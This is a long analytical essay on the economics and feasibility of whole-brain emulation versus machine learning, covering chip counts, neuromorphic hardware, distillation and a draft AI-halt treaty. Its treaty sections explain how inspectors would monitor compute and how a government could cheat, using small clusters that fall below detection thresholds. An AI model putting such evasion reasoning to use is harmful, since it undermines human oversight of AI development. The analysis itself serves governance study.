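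A connectome would help much more with the drives than with the cortex. In the cortex, it mostly shows what a particular brain has learned and gives only indirect evidence of how that learning happened. Researchers have also studied cortical circuits in great detail already, so one more map would add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and in a comment on the 2026 post, Byrnes estimates that scientists carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries. A connectome could show scientists which groups to study first.

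Marblestone and Payne similarly argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the pieces of cortex mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They say mapping these structures could help researchers design better goals for AI.

The post's author is more doubtful and thinks publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations easier to build. They disagree partly because their priorities differ. Byrnes would accept a small risk of speeding up AI to make progress on alignment, whereas the post's author puts more weight on delaying AGI and doubts that anyone can reliably tell which research is worth that risk.

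Even if Byrnes is right, this supports mapping brains, not an emulation-first strategy. Byrnes thinks that if a human connectome were ready before anyone understood the cortex well enough to build brain-like AI, emulation might arrive almost as soon as brain-like AI. With good secrecy and luck, emulations might then have a few years without competition from brain-like AI. But Byrnes also expected language models to level off before they could transform the world. If they don't, emulation could arrive at the same time as brain-like AI and still be years behind the machine-learning systems that transform the world.

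### Circumstances in which somebody could pay

A developer that was years ahead of its rivals could handle the extra computing, at least for a while. It might have such a lead because it controlled most of the world's chips or because its AI had greatly sped up its research. In the second case, the lead would come from machine learning, and the developer would have to stop relying on machine learning for at least some of its most important work. It would have to switch early, because the amount of emulated work it could do before rivals caught up would shrink every month.

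Some buyers might want a human mind at any price, but most of them could hire a living person for about a two-hundredth as much. The demand would therefore have to come from people who wanted a particular person who was dying or already dead. A billionaire, for example, might pay $350 million a year to keep living as an emulation. Such customers could keep an emulation company in business without it having to compete with machine learning. They would do little for safety unless the company also emulated people whom others had chosen for their trustworthiness.

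A large state could afford $35 billion a year for a research staff. But money wouldn't make up for the lost time, and governments may be even less patient than companies. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, competitors that see coming second as infinitely bad have a rational motive to drop safety measures in favour of speed. A state that saw AI that way would be a poor sponsor for emulation, the slower technology.

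The effect of a subsidy would also depend on how good the emulations were. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a competitor that is much more safety-conscious than the rest often makes a disaster less likely, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful. A faithful copy of an exceptionally trustworthy person might be in the first group, and a copy with slightly wrong learning rules, whose character drifted after a few months, might be in the second.

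Finally, rivals' systems might prove too unsafe to use. An emulated researcher costs about $318,000 a day more than the AI that OpenAI's median researcher uses. Paying the extra would save a company money on average if each day of the AI's work carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing the company more than $318 million. But this counts only the company's own losses, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others.

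Even then, most companies would go back to living employees, who are much cheaper than emulations. The strategy would also require every serious rival to find machine learning unusable. If one of them decided the risk was acceptable, the careful company would again be paying a hundred times as much for the same work.

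## Would an international halt on AI development make room for emulations?

An enforced halt on more capable AI would give an emulation project time and stop the compute overhead from growing. It wouldn't make emulations affordable, and the most detailed published draft treaty for such a halt would also restrict the chip improvements that could make them cheaper. A single emulation would need over a thousand times the computing that the draft allows anyone to run without inspection. It would also need an exemption that the United States or China could veto. Neither government has agreed to a halt.

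### Who wants a halt first

According to the memo behind the 20,000-chip estimate, emulations have no useful role while companies develop AI freely, because AI would arrive earlier and cost less. The memo's best case for emulation research is a world where governments have recognised the danger and imposed a moratorium. Gradual enhancement depends most on a moratorium, because everybody would have to stop improving AI for years while a project slowly made a copied person more intelligent.

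MIRI, the institute that released Salamon and Shulman's talk, has linked a halt on AI development with emulation. According to a passage quoted in the discussion under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI leaders Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought people should enhance their intelligence, for example by uploading, before trying to solve alignment.

MIRI's more recent documents focus on the halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers several possible futures and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, "Off Switch and Halt". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) restated the case for it.

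Yudkowsky and Soares now recommend enhancing humans biologically. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call this the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown, though they are very uncertain that it would work. They suggest that researchers a step or two beyond Einstein might learn to notice their own rationalisations and stop trusting clever ideas that don't work. These researchers would come "pre-aligned" because they would have the same kind of brain and emotions as other people. But they would need years or decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan can't run alongside AI development.

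This argument carries over to emulations if the copies are faithful. But an emulation needs $350 million a year of computing, far more than a living genius's salary, so biological enhancement would be a strong competitor during a long halt. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents uploading as a "third way" that doesn't require slowing AI, but this claim is hard to believe if emulation arrives after AGI.

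A long halt also gives ordinary researchers more time. Suppose they start work on the first day, while emulations take T years to build and then run at five times real time. An emulated researcher will have done as much thinking as an ordinary one once the halt has lasted 1.25 × T years, which is 15 months if T is one year and 12.5 years if T is ten. An emulation that runs only in real time never catches up, however long the halt lasts.

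### What a halt would do to the overhead

Machine learning gets cheaper mainly because developers find better algorithms and train better models. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, along with research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop. The ban might last decades. An overhead of 100 would stay near 100 during that time instead of growing several-fold a year, although companies could still cut prices or find better ways to prompt old models.

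However, emulations would also stop getting much cheaper. The draft treaty restricts research into more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, partly because efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide. At the recent rate of improvement, an emulation that cost 200 times a professional's pay would match that pay in about 13 years, but if chips stopped improving, it would still cost about 200 times as much. The treaty's governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

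People could keep using existing AI models, so emulations would still be a poor choice for ordinary work. But a sponsor would no longer have to keep up with rivals whose systems improve every month. It could pay $35 billion a year for 100 emulated researchers until they finished their work, though ten years would cost $350 billion.

A slowdown would help less than a halt. In their introduction to a July 2026 podcast interview, Rodriguez and Cox describe "Plan A", a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development. Even with the slowdown, only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. AI would have to keep improving to replace so many workers, and the overhead would keep growing.

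The halt would also have to be worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Either way, an emulation would have little time to work once built.

### The exemption an emulation would need

Scher and colleagues would require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. An emulation on 20,000 to 40,000 chips would use 1,250 to 2,500 times the chip limit. Even a mouse emulation, at 1 to 2 terabytes, might exceed the memory limit. Larger clusters would remain legal, including privately owned ones, as long as inspectors could verify what the chips were doing.

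The monitoring would have to be strict, because the chips for one emulation would also make a powerful training cluster. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 training operations, while 20,000 would take 14 hours.

Running an emulation might itself count as prohibited training. Scher and colleagues define AI broadly enough to include an emulated person, and their definition of training covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters by a learning method. Forming a memory of a conversation would change the emulation's synapses, though it is debatable whether that counts as optimisation.

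How soon an emulation reached the limits would depend on which operations the inspectors counted. A real-time emulation performs about 3 × 10^17 operations per second to simulate its neurons. If all of these counted, it would take about nine hours to pass 10^22 operations, the level above which training needs approval, and 39 days to reach the 10^24 limit. If only the operations for spike-timing-dependent learning counted, about 10^16 per second, it would reach the limit in just over three years.

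The sponsor would therefore need an exemption. The draft lets the treaty's technical body exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, even if they exceed the training limit. An emulation's exemption would have to cover continuous learning by biological rules, which would otherwise have to be on the treaty's list of approved training methods. It would also have to cover fitting the model to brain recordings, which is training in the ordinary sense.

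The science needed for emulation might also require permission. Scher and colleagues mention in their notes that governments might restrict connectomics and brain-inspired AI if these fields seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Restricting them would be a reasonable precaution if partial emulations would give AI developers useful components, but it could stop an emulation project before it scanned anyone.

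An exemption for ordinary emulations also wouldn't permit unlimited enhancement. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could destroy humanity, whether or not it would want to, so an emulation enhanced to that level would be illegal even if it were kind.

### Could an inspector recognise an emulation?

An inspector could probably distinguish a declared emulation from ordinary machine-learning training. Training keeps the chips' tensor cores busy, while an emulation hardly uses them and constantly exchanges spikes between chips. The methods Scher and colleagues propose include power and network measurements and monitoring devices on the chips. These should reveal the differences, but nobody has an emulation to test them on.

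Some simpler safeguards wouldn't work. Inspectors could make training impractical by requiring slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model does, but an emulation needs fast links too. Disabling the chips' tensor cores would do less harm to the emulation, but wouldn't be enough on its own to prevent training. Using only their ordinary cores at half of peak speed, 20,000 H100s could still perform 10^24 operations in about nine days.

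Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Rerunning an hour of an emulation would put a person through that hour again and cost $40,000.

Inspectors would find it much harder to tell a copied person from a brain-inspired AI built with the same neuron models, because both would produce similar spikes and use computer memory in the same way. They would have to confirm that the wiring came from a particular person's scan and that nobody had altered it. Reading the scan and the running model closely enough to do this could expose the person's private memories.

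Even an authentic copy of a human AI researcher could break the treaty by working out a better training algorithm, and the chips' power use would not reveal it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. They propose interviews for human scientists and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Inspectors could question emulated scientists too, but this would offer no more certainty than questioning living ones.

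If inspectors couldn't get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. That would suspend the emulated person, perhaps indefinitely, although the operator could restart a saved copy if the inspectors later allowed it.

### Why the overhead makes cheating easier

A government that secretly trained or stole a better AI model could match an emulation project with far fewer chips. For 100 emulated researchers on 2 million H100s, it would need:

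- 20,000 chips at an overhead of 100
- 2,000 chips at an overhead of 1,000
- 16 chips at an overhead of 125,000

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A cheat with an overhead advantage of 100 would therefore probably need a detectable data centre, while one with an advantage of 125,000 could use a cluster small enough to escape the reporting rules.

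This leaves out the chips needed to train the model, but secret research could reduce those too. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to train an AI to a given ability falls threefold a year. If secret research kept up that pace for three years, a training run that now takes 16 H100s two years would take the same chips 27 days. Cheating would therefore become easier during the halt even if the overhead of emulations relative to legal AI stayed the same.

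A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would have no reason to build it. It would be more tempted to if it trusted its own developers or suspected that a rival was already cheating. Emulations could add to the suspicion, because each side would have to let the other run huge computing clusters whose work was difficult to inspect.

### What arriving sooner is worth

The memo includes a simple model of how much it would help to have emulations sooner if a halt might collapse. The halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulations take T months to build. The chance that the halt lasts that long is e^(−hT), and the chance that it then collapses within a short period of Δ months is about hΔ. Finishing Δ months sooner makes a difference only if the halt would have collapsed in that period, so the gain is about:

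hΔ × e^(−hT)

If h is very low, the halt will probably last long enough anyway. If h is very high, it will probably collapse long before the emulations are ready. The gain is greatest in between, at h = 1/T, where the average life of the halt equals the time needed to build an emulation. Substituting this value gives a maximum of:

Δ ÷ (eT)

With T = 12 months and Δ = 0.3 months, that is 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or 0.9 percent. The memo lowers this to 0.3 percent because the real collapse rate is unlikely to be the ideal one. It then multiplies by a 1 percent chance that emulations are useful and the world agrees to a moratorium, and assumes that getting emulations before the collapse would reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points. By this estimate, spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would reduce the risk by about 3 in a million.

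The algebra is correct, but every input is a guess. The estimated benefit is proportional to both the 1 percent and the 10 percentage points, so putting the chance of the required world at 10 percent instead of 1 percent would make it ten times as large.

The 12 months may be the wrong figure for the kind of halt MIRI wants. It assumes that AGI does most of the work of creating the emulation. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, so people would have to build emulations with the weaker AI available when the halt began. Ten years might then be optimistic. The table gives the gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner under different assumptions:

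| Time to build an emulation | Average life of the halt | Chance that the halt lasts long enough | Gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 37% | 0.9% |
| 1 year | 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 0.005% | 0.0001% |
| 10 years | 10 years | 37% | 0.09% |
| 10 years | 32 years | 73% | 0.06% |

With T at ten years, the maximum gain falls tenfold, to 0.09 percent. But early spending might save more than 0.3 months, because that estimate is based on AGI soon redoing most of the work. Saving one year out of ten would be worth up to 3.7 percent, four times the memo's maximum. A halt that began before AGI would have to last much longer, but it could strengthen the case for funding emulation early.

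The 32 years in the last row is how long the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted, from its signing in 1987 until the United States withdrew in 2019. One treaty is weak evidence. An AI halt could also become less stable over time if the amount of computing needed to cheat kept falling, and assuming a constant collapse rate would then be too optimistic for long projects.

The model also counts the first emulation's arrival as success. If emulations took a year to build and then needed five years to solve the alignment problem, the halt would have to last six years, and the maximum gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner would fall to 0.15 percent.

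### Where governments stand

In 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the US government about AI training runs above 10^26 operations, 100 times the draft treaty's limit. The order didn't restrict how much computing companies could use, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

China may be more open to talks. In a memo updated in October 2026, MIRI collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures as evidence that China has been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. However, MIRI is campaigning for an agreement, and a government that supports global governance may still refuse to let American inspectors into its data centres.

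When the draft treaty appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still acknowledged that the political will for it didn't exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures such as a joint US–Chinese declaration on responsible AI development. Those early measures would do little to help an emulation project, because machine learning could keep improving until the restrictions on training and research took effect.

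## What could make emulations cheaper to run?

An emulation that still simulates the brain's own mechanism might become up to about 65 times cheaper to run than the central estimate of 20,000 H100s. That figure comes from multiplying several optimistic guesses, and falling machine-learning prices could cancel most or all of the competitive gain within two years. Distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate the emulation, might save far more, but nobody has a human emulation to try it on yet.

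The central estimate already includes event-driven synapses, 16-bit numbers and moderate pruning. After those savings, the chips are needed mainly to hold about 2 petabytes of data, and their arithmetic circuits would be idle about three-quarters of the time when the emulation runs in real time. A further saving reduces the number of chips only if it shrinks the data or makes fast memory cheaper.

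### Simpler neurons

Once synapses are event-driven, the neurons account for 3.0 × 10^17 of the remaining 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 94 percent. Each one takes about 3,450 operations per simulated millisecond, because the detailed scenario gives it five compartments with explicit ion channels. There are two obvious ways to simplify it:

- One compartment instead of five: the neurons' arithmetic falls 5-fold and the total about 4-fold.
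- An integrate-and-fire neuron at 40 operations per millisecond: the neurons' arithmetic falls 86-fold and the total about 16-fold.

Beyond that point the synapses dominate again, so even simpler neurons would save little.

Neither change noticeably reduces the number of chips, because the state of all 86 billion neurons fills only about 7 terabytes, a third of a percent of the total. The changes would instead help the emulation run faster. At five times real time, each step has to finish within 20 microseconds. The neuron arithmetic takes about 11 microseconds, which single-compartment neurons would cut to about 2. But the chips would still have to fetch synapses five times as fast, which 20,000 H100s probably can't do. Simpler neurons therefore help mainly on hardware with more memory bandwidth.

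The safest cells to simplify first are the tiny ones in the cerebellum, which make up most of the brain's neurons and hardly need five compartments each. Simplifying them alone could reduce the neurons' arithmetic by up to a factor of five while leaving the cortex in full detail.

Simplifying cortical neurons is riskier. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a model neuron with several compartments can reproduce electrical spikes that stay within one branch, and the way a branch responds when several inputs arrive together. A single-compartment neuron can't do either. If thinking depends on these effects, the simpler model would not reproduce the original brain's thinking, even with the same wiring.

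### What the fruit fly shows

The best evidence for using simple neuron models comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled more than 125,000 neurons as identical integrate-and-fire units. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses in the connectome, and used predictions of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. They adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron's voltage.

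In one test, researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether the activity reached a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The activity reached it in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it did so in only 1 run out of 100. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring, and the model didn't need to simulate neurons in detail to produce it.

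Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, and 91 percent were correct. This figure somewhat overstates how good the model is. Many of the predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types, in which the team activated one type at a time with light and watched for proboscis movement. The model predicted movement for 11 types and was right about 10 of them. It predicted no movement for the other 95 and was right about 91. That is 95 percent correct, but guessing "no movement" every time would have scored 87 percent. On the predictions outside the screen, the model was 84 percent correct.

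Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect. In a living fly, it may silence another neuron that was holding a circuit back. The model also failed on a cell type that seems to signal with neuropeptides, which spread beyond individual synapses. Shiu and colleagues don't expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate, and they warn that it may be poor at precise timing. They tested mainly which neurons respond in feeding and grooming, two fairly simple behaviours, whereas an emulated researcher would have to reproduce much more than this correctly, and for much longer.

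The 91 percent figure reappeared in March 2026, when Andregg announced that Eon's uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The announcement doesn't describe a behavioural test. Since Eon used Shiu's brain model, the number probably comes from the 2024 experiments, which didn't involve a virtual body.

Critics first complained that Eon Systems had published no methods. Eon published them two days after Andregg's announcement, but they strengthened a different objection. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that separately trained controllers move the body, so a short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed at sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. Eon simulated none of the about 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn the brain's commands into leg movements in a living fly.

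Some of Eon's advisers were unconvinced. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who had advised the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, argues that a proper test must compare activity inside the model's circuits with known biological patterns. Until somebody runs that test, Eon's fly adds little to the case that Shiu and colleagues had already made for simple neuron models.

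### Chips that work more like brains

Neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from the brain, suit this workload better than GPUs do. They consist of many small processors, each with its own memory beside it. When a simulated neuron fires, its processor sends a short message to the processors that hold the receiving synapses, so irregular wiring causes much less delay.

The fruit fly provides a direct test. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran Shiu's model on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 research chips and compared it with the original software on conventional hardware:

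| Average firing rate | Loihi 2, time per simulated second | Conventional hardware | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 0.28 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 37-fold |
| 10 per second | 1.7 seconds | 11.5 seconds | 7-fold |
| 40 per second | 5.8 seconds | 14.0 seconds | 2.4-fold |

Run times on Loihi depend strongly on the number of spikes, as expected with event-driven simulation. Firing rates mattered much less on the Fudan team's GPU cluster. Cortical neurons fire rarely enough to put a human emulation in the part of the table favourable to Loihi. But the 37-fold figure probably overstates Loihi's advantage, because the comparison was with a general-purpose simulator rather than software tuned for H100s.

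Wang and colleagues also tried time steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1. This made the simulation 1.2 to 4.3 times faster, with the smallest gain at the highest firing rate. However, they had to round the delay between neurons from 1.8 milliseconds to 2. That may be acceptable for simulating a fly's response to sugar, but it could matter for a brain that learns from the exact timing of spikes.

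The main weakness of these chips is storage. Some fly neurons receive more than 10,000 connections, too many for the small memory beside each Loihi processor. Wang and colleagues solved this by letting connections of equal strength share one entry, so that no neuron needed more than 165 entries. This works only because the strengths never change. In an emulation that learns, each synapse needs its own entry.

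The published sizes of the largest neuromorphic machines don't show this problem, because they are capacities rather than measurements of a working brain model. Zanichelli and colleagues list Intel's Hala Point at 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, so about 1,300 such machines would seem to match the human brain's 170 trillion synapses. China's Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University announced in 2025, has room for about 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, so it would take 1,700 of them.

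Hala Point's 1,152 Loihi 2 chips have about 18 gigabytes of synaptic memory in total, based on the memory per processor that Wang and colleagues report. That is less than a quarter of one H100's memory, or about one bit for each of Hala Point's 128 billion synapses. An unpruned emulation with 16-bit numbers needs about 3.5 petabytes, or roughly 20 bytes per synapse, so storing it would take about 190,000 Hala Points.

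SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible because its 152 small processors run ordinary software. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, report that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 simple neurons and handle 1.8 billion synaptic events per second, with steps of 1 millisecond. For a human brain in real time, these figures imply:

- To simulate the neurons: 86 billion ÷ 150,000 = about 570,000 chips
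- To deliver one spike per second to each synapse: 170 trillion ÷ 1.8 billion = about 94,000 chips
- To hold 3.5 petabytes in the 8 gigabytes of external memory that each chip can have: about 440,000 chips

The last figure is hypothetical, because the software for spiking networks can't yet use the external memory. Without it, each chip has about 20 megabytes, and the emulation would need more than 170 million chips. External memory would also be slow. All 440,000 chips together could read about 2.8 petabytes per second, a quarter of the traffic an emulation generates in real time. The largest machine the designers envisage has 10 million processors, or about 66,000 chips.

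A SpiNNaker2 chip draws about 1.25 watts with all its processors busy, so 570,000 of them would draw 0.7 megawatts before external memory, compared with 27 megawatts for an emulation on 20,000 H100s. But at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 27 megawatts costs $2,700 an hour, which is only about 7 percent of the H100s' $40,000 rental price, so even a chip that used no power would hardly make emulations competitive.

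In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a single SpiNNaker2 chip ran a small network at 5 to 12 microseconds per step, 100 to 1,000 times faster than a consumer processor or GPU. That would be fast enough to run at five times real time, but the network fitted on one chip, which didn't have to wait for others. Much of the advantage disappeared when the researchers included the time and energy needed to exchange data with the chip. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) found large energy savings for models of a worm's nervous system, mostly because the simulations finished sooner. The paper also suggests that storing and routing connections may limit such systems more than the number of neuron compartments does.

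A better chip for emulation might look like an H100 with most of its arithmetic units removed. An H100 can read its whole memory about 37 times per second, and a real-time emulation needs the equivalent of 10 to 30 full reads per second, after allowing for the inefficiency of scattered access. The H100's memory is therefore about fast enough for its size, but the chip has far more arithmetic capacity than an emulation needs. Holding the unpruned data takes about 44,000 H100s, while fewer than 5,000 could do all the arithmetic at peak speed. Simpler neuron models would widen that gap and let designers remove even more arithmetic units.

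A chip like this might cut the cost of an emulation two- to fivefold. This is a guess, because fast memory is expensive and a chip with few buyers would have to be priced higher to cover its design costs.

### What ordinary hardware progress adds

Computers also improve without anyone designing them for emulation. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has more than 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold an unpruned emulation that learns, even if it uses 32-bit numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues compare it with Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, which had 10 terabytes. Memory grew about 540-fold in two decades, or 37 percent a year, while arithmetic speed grew about 42,400-fold, or 70 percent a year.

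If memory per dollar also improved by 37 percent a year, an emulation would become ten times cheaper in about seven years. Like other improvements in general-purpose chips, this would help emulations compete with people but not with machine learning.

### Leaving parts of the brain out

An emulated researcher doesn't need to balance or digest food, so a developer might omit the brain regions that control the body. The savings would be smaller than their size suggests, because the cortex probably has about 160 trillion of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. Removing everything else, including the whole cerebellum, would then save only about 6 percent of the memory.

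Any large saving has to come from the cortex. The best candidates are the areas that process vision and control movement, which a small trained network might replace. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the argument that this could leave the person intact, because people can lose limbs, or have devices replace their cochleas or retinas, and keep their memories and personality. The brain's sensory areas also form orderly maps, where engineers could connect artificial inputs.

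However, the visual cortex is much harder to replace than the retina. People use visual areas to imagine things as well as to see them, so a mathematician who thinks in diagrams might lose an important ability. Some patients can still think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue, but that doesn't mean they think as well as before. Removing a quarter of the cortex's synapses would reduce the memory needed to run the emulation by a factor of about 1.3. Some of those synapses would be weak ones that pruning had already deleted, so the two savings partly overlap.

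Simplifying the simulated body would save even less. The 20,000 chips are for the brain alone, so a crude body would only avoid adding to that number.

### Training a smaller network to copy the emulation

Distillation would go further by replacing the simulation itself. Developers would run the full emulation as a teacher, record what it does, and train another network, the student, to do the same with less compute. The student wouldn't need a separate entry for every synapse, and it could consist of dense matrix multiplications, which GPUs do about 15 times faster than the arithmetic in a brain simulation.

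The student could learn from what the emulated person says and does. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simple example. Researchers trained a network on the movements of real flies until it could make a virtual fly walk and fly in the same way. The network does not reproduce the fly's wiring.

Alternatively, the student could learn from the teacher's neural activity. Developers would record all the signals entering and leaving a brain region, train a small network to turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and use it in place of that region. They could test each replacement while still simulating the rest of the brain in full.

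Neural activity carries far more information than behaviour. A neuron that fires once per second on average, timed to the nearest millisecond, produces about 11 bits per second. 86 billion such neurons would produce at most about 10^12 bits per second, and the real figure is lower because neurons often fire together and repeat each other's information. Speech carries roughly 40 bits per second, or about 1.3 billion bits in a year of nonstop talking. One second of the teacher's neural activity could provide hundreds of times as much data as that year of speech.

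The difference matters because the teacher is so expensive to run. At $40,000 an hour, a year of nonstop talking would cost $350 million and yield about 160 megabytes of information. A network trained on that would have too little data, as would a language model trained on a diary.

Nobody can record a whole mammalian brain in this way, so researchers train current models on much less data. In 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice. It predicted how individual neurons would respond to new videos, including artificial patterns unlike the natural scenes in its training data. It needed little extra data to do the same for another mouse. This is good evidence that a trained network can reproduce how a brain region responds to what an animal sees.

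It is weaker evidence that the network could replace the region. In a running emulation, each student's output would feed into other regions and their output would feed back into it, so small errors could build up. Tests of such predictions also tend to be short. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, a benchmark in which a model receives 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons and must predict the next 30 seconds.

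Developers could test distillation on part of a brain long before anyone emulates a person. According to an Allen Institute article of May 2026, researchers have a model of 230,000 neurons in a column of the mouse visual cortex, about 0.3 percent of the mouse's brain. Developers could record every neuron in the model for as long as they liked, which they can't do in a living mouse. That would remove one of the main obstacles to purely data-driven models, the shortage of recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that accurate prediction of even the roundworm's 300 or so neurons would take almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

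The hardest thing to distil is how a person changes. A student with fixed parameters could copy the next few seconds of thought but couldn't form memories, so the student would also have to learn from experience as the teacher does. Training it to do so might require examples of the teacher's thoughts and beliefs developing over years. If the teacher ran at five times real time, each example covering five subjective years would take one calendar year and cost $350 million. Running more copies would provide more examples, but none would finish sooner, and each copy of the person would have to live through those years to produce training data.

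### How far compression might go

Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to perform the brain's tasks, which gives a rough guide to how small a student model might be. This figure is about 1/600 of the 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s in the central case of the 20,000-chip estimate.

Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s allows about 6 operations per spike if each of 170 trillion synapses receives one spike per second. The detailed scenario uses about 100, plus the arithmetic for the neurons. A very crude simulation could therefore fit within the estimate, if such a simulation were good enough, so the estimate doesn't depend on engineers finding a radically better way to think.

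Distillation might not get that far, for several reasons. Carlsmith's estimate left up to a 10 percent chance that the brain's work needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times as much. The estimate was also for performing the brain's tasks, not for reproducing a particular person. A program could meet that standard by solving every problem a mathematician could solve, without sharing any of the mathematician's memories. And even if a suitable program exists, training might not find it.

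Carlsmith's estimate also doesn't directly cover memory, which determines the emulation's cost. A single H100 running at peak speed could do the arithmetic, but if the student still needed one byte for each of the brain's synapses, it would need 170 terabytes, the memory of about 2,100 H100s. To fit on a single chip, it would have to store everything that makes the person distinctive in 80 gigabytes, 1/25,000 of the memory in the central case.

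### Which savings multiply

The table starts from the overhead of 133 estimated from the AI spending of OpenAI's median researcher. The factors are at the optimistic end of their ranges. In every row but the last, the overhead is what remains if that row's saving and all those above it succeed.

| Saving | Factor | How it combines with the others | Overhead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-driven synapses, 16-bit numbers, moderate pruning | Already counted | Included in the 20,000 chips | 133 |
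| Heavier pruning | 2 | Multiplies with cheaper memory | 67 |
| Leaving out a quarter of the cortex | 1.3 | Partly overlaps with pruning | 51 |
| Chips designed for emulation | 5 | Multiplies with both of the above | 10 |
| Simpler neurons, to run at five times real time | 5 | Needs five times the memory bandwidth; saves almost nothing without it | 2 |
| General hardware progress | About 1.4 to 1.5 a year | Multiplies, but machine learning gets it too | 2 |
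| Distillation | 9 to 20,000 | Replaces the other savings | 14 to 0.007 |

Without distillation, an hour of emulated work would cost about $600 even if everything else succeeded, three times a professional's rate. If pruning, omitting regions and simplifying neurons saved nothing, and special chips only halved the cost, the overhead would still be 67. Even the best-case overhead of 2 would grow to about 150 in two years if machine learning kept getting cheaper at its average past rate, or to about 20 at the slowest measured rate.

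The cost range for distillation is so wide because the cost depends on the size of the student model. A student with one byte per synapse would cost about $4,200 an hour to run, while one that fitted on a single H100 would cost $2 an hour, far less than the AI that OpenAI's researchers use today.

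## Would cheaper emulations keep their human motivations?

It depends on how developers make them cheaper. Better chips and exact shortcuts in the arithmetic leave the model of the brain unchanged, so the copied person should want the same things as before. But with only those savings, emulated research would cost roughly 75 to 190 times as much as machine learning does today. Distillation could save far more, but it replaces the brain's mechanism with a network that only behaves like the brain, and the case for trusting an emulation depends on keeping that mechanism.

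Nobody knows which parts of a brain make someone honest or loyal, so a developer can't keep those and discard the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues' report includes a scale for rating brain models, though it doesn't address whether an emulation would preserve the original's personality. A model at the top of the scale has the complete personality, behaves correctly in situations its makers had no data about, and keeps learning for years. Developers who want to cut costs can most easily test for familiar behaviour over a few seconds, which is at the bottom of the scale.

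### Training a network to fill the gaps

Even developers who want a faithful copy may not know all the biology. They could fill each gap with a neural network and train it until the whole model works. The 2026 post that calls emulation research harmful by default argues that every such repair weakens the safety case, because training finds something that works, which may not be what the brain does. In its example, a copy is just like a human for 30 seconds, but its learning rules came from training that rewarded only learning ability. As the copy learns, it gradually becomes less human but no less intelligent.

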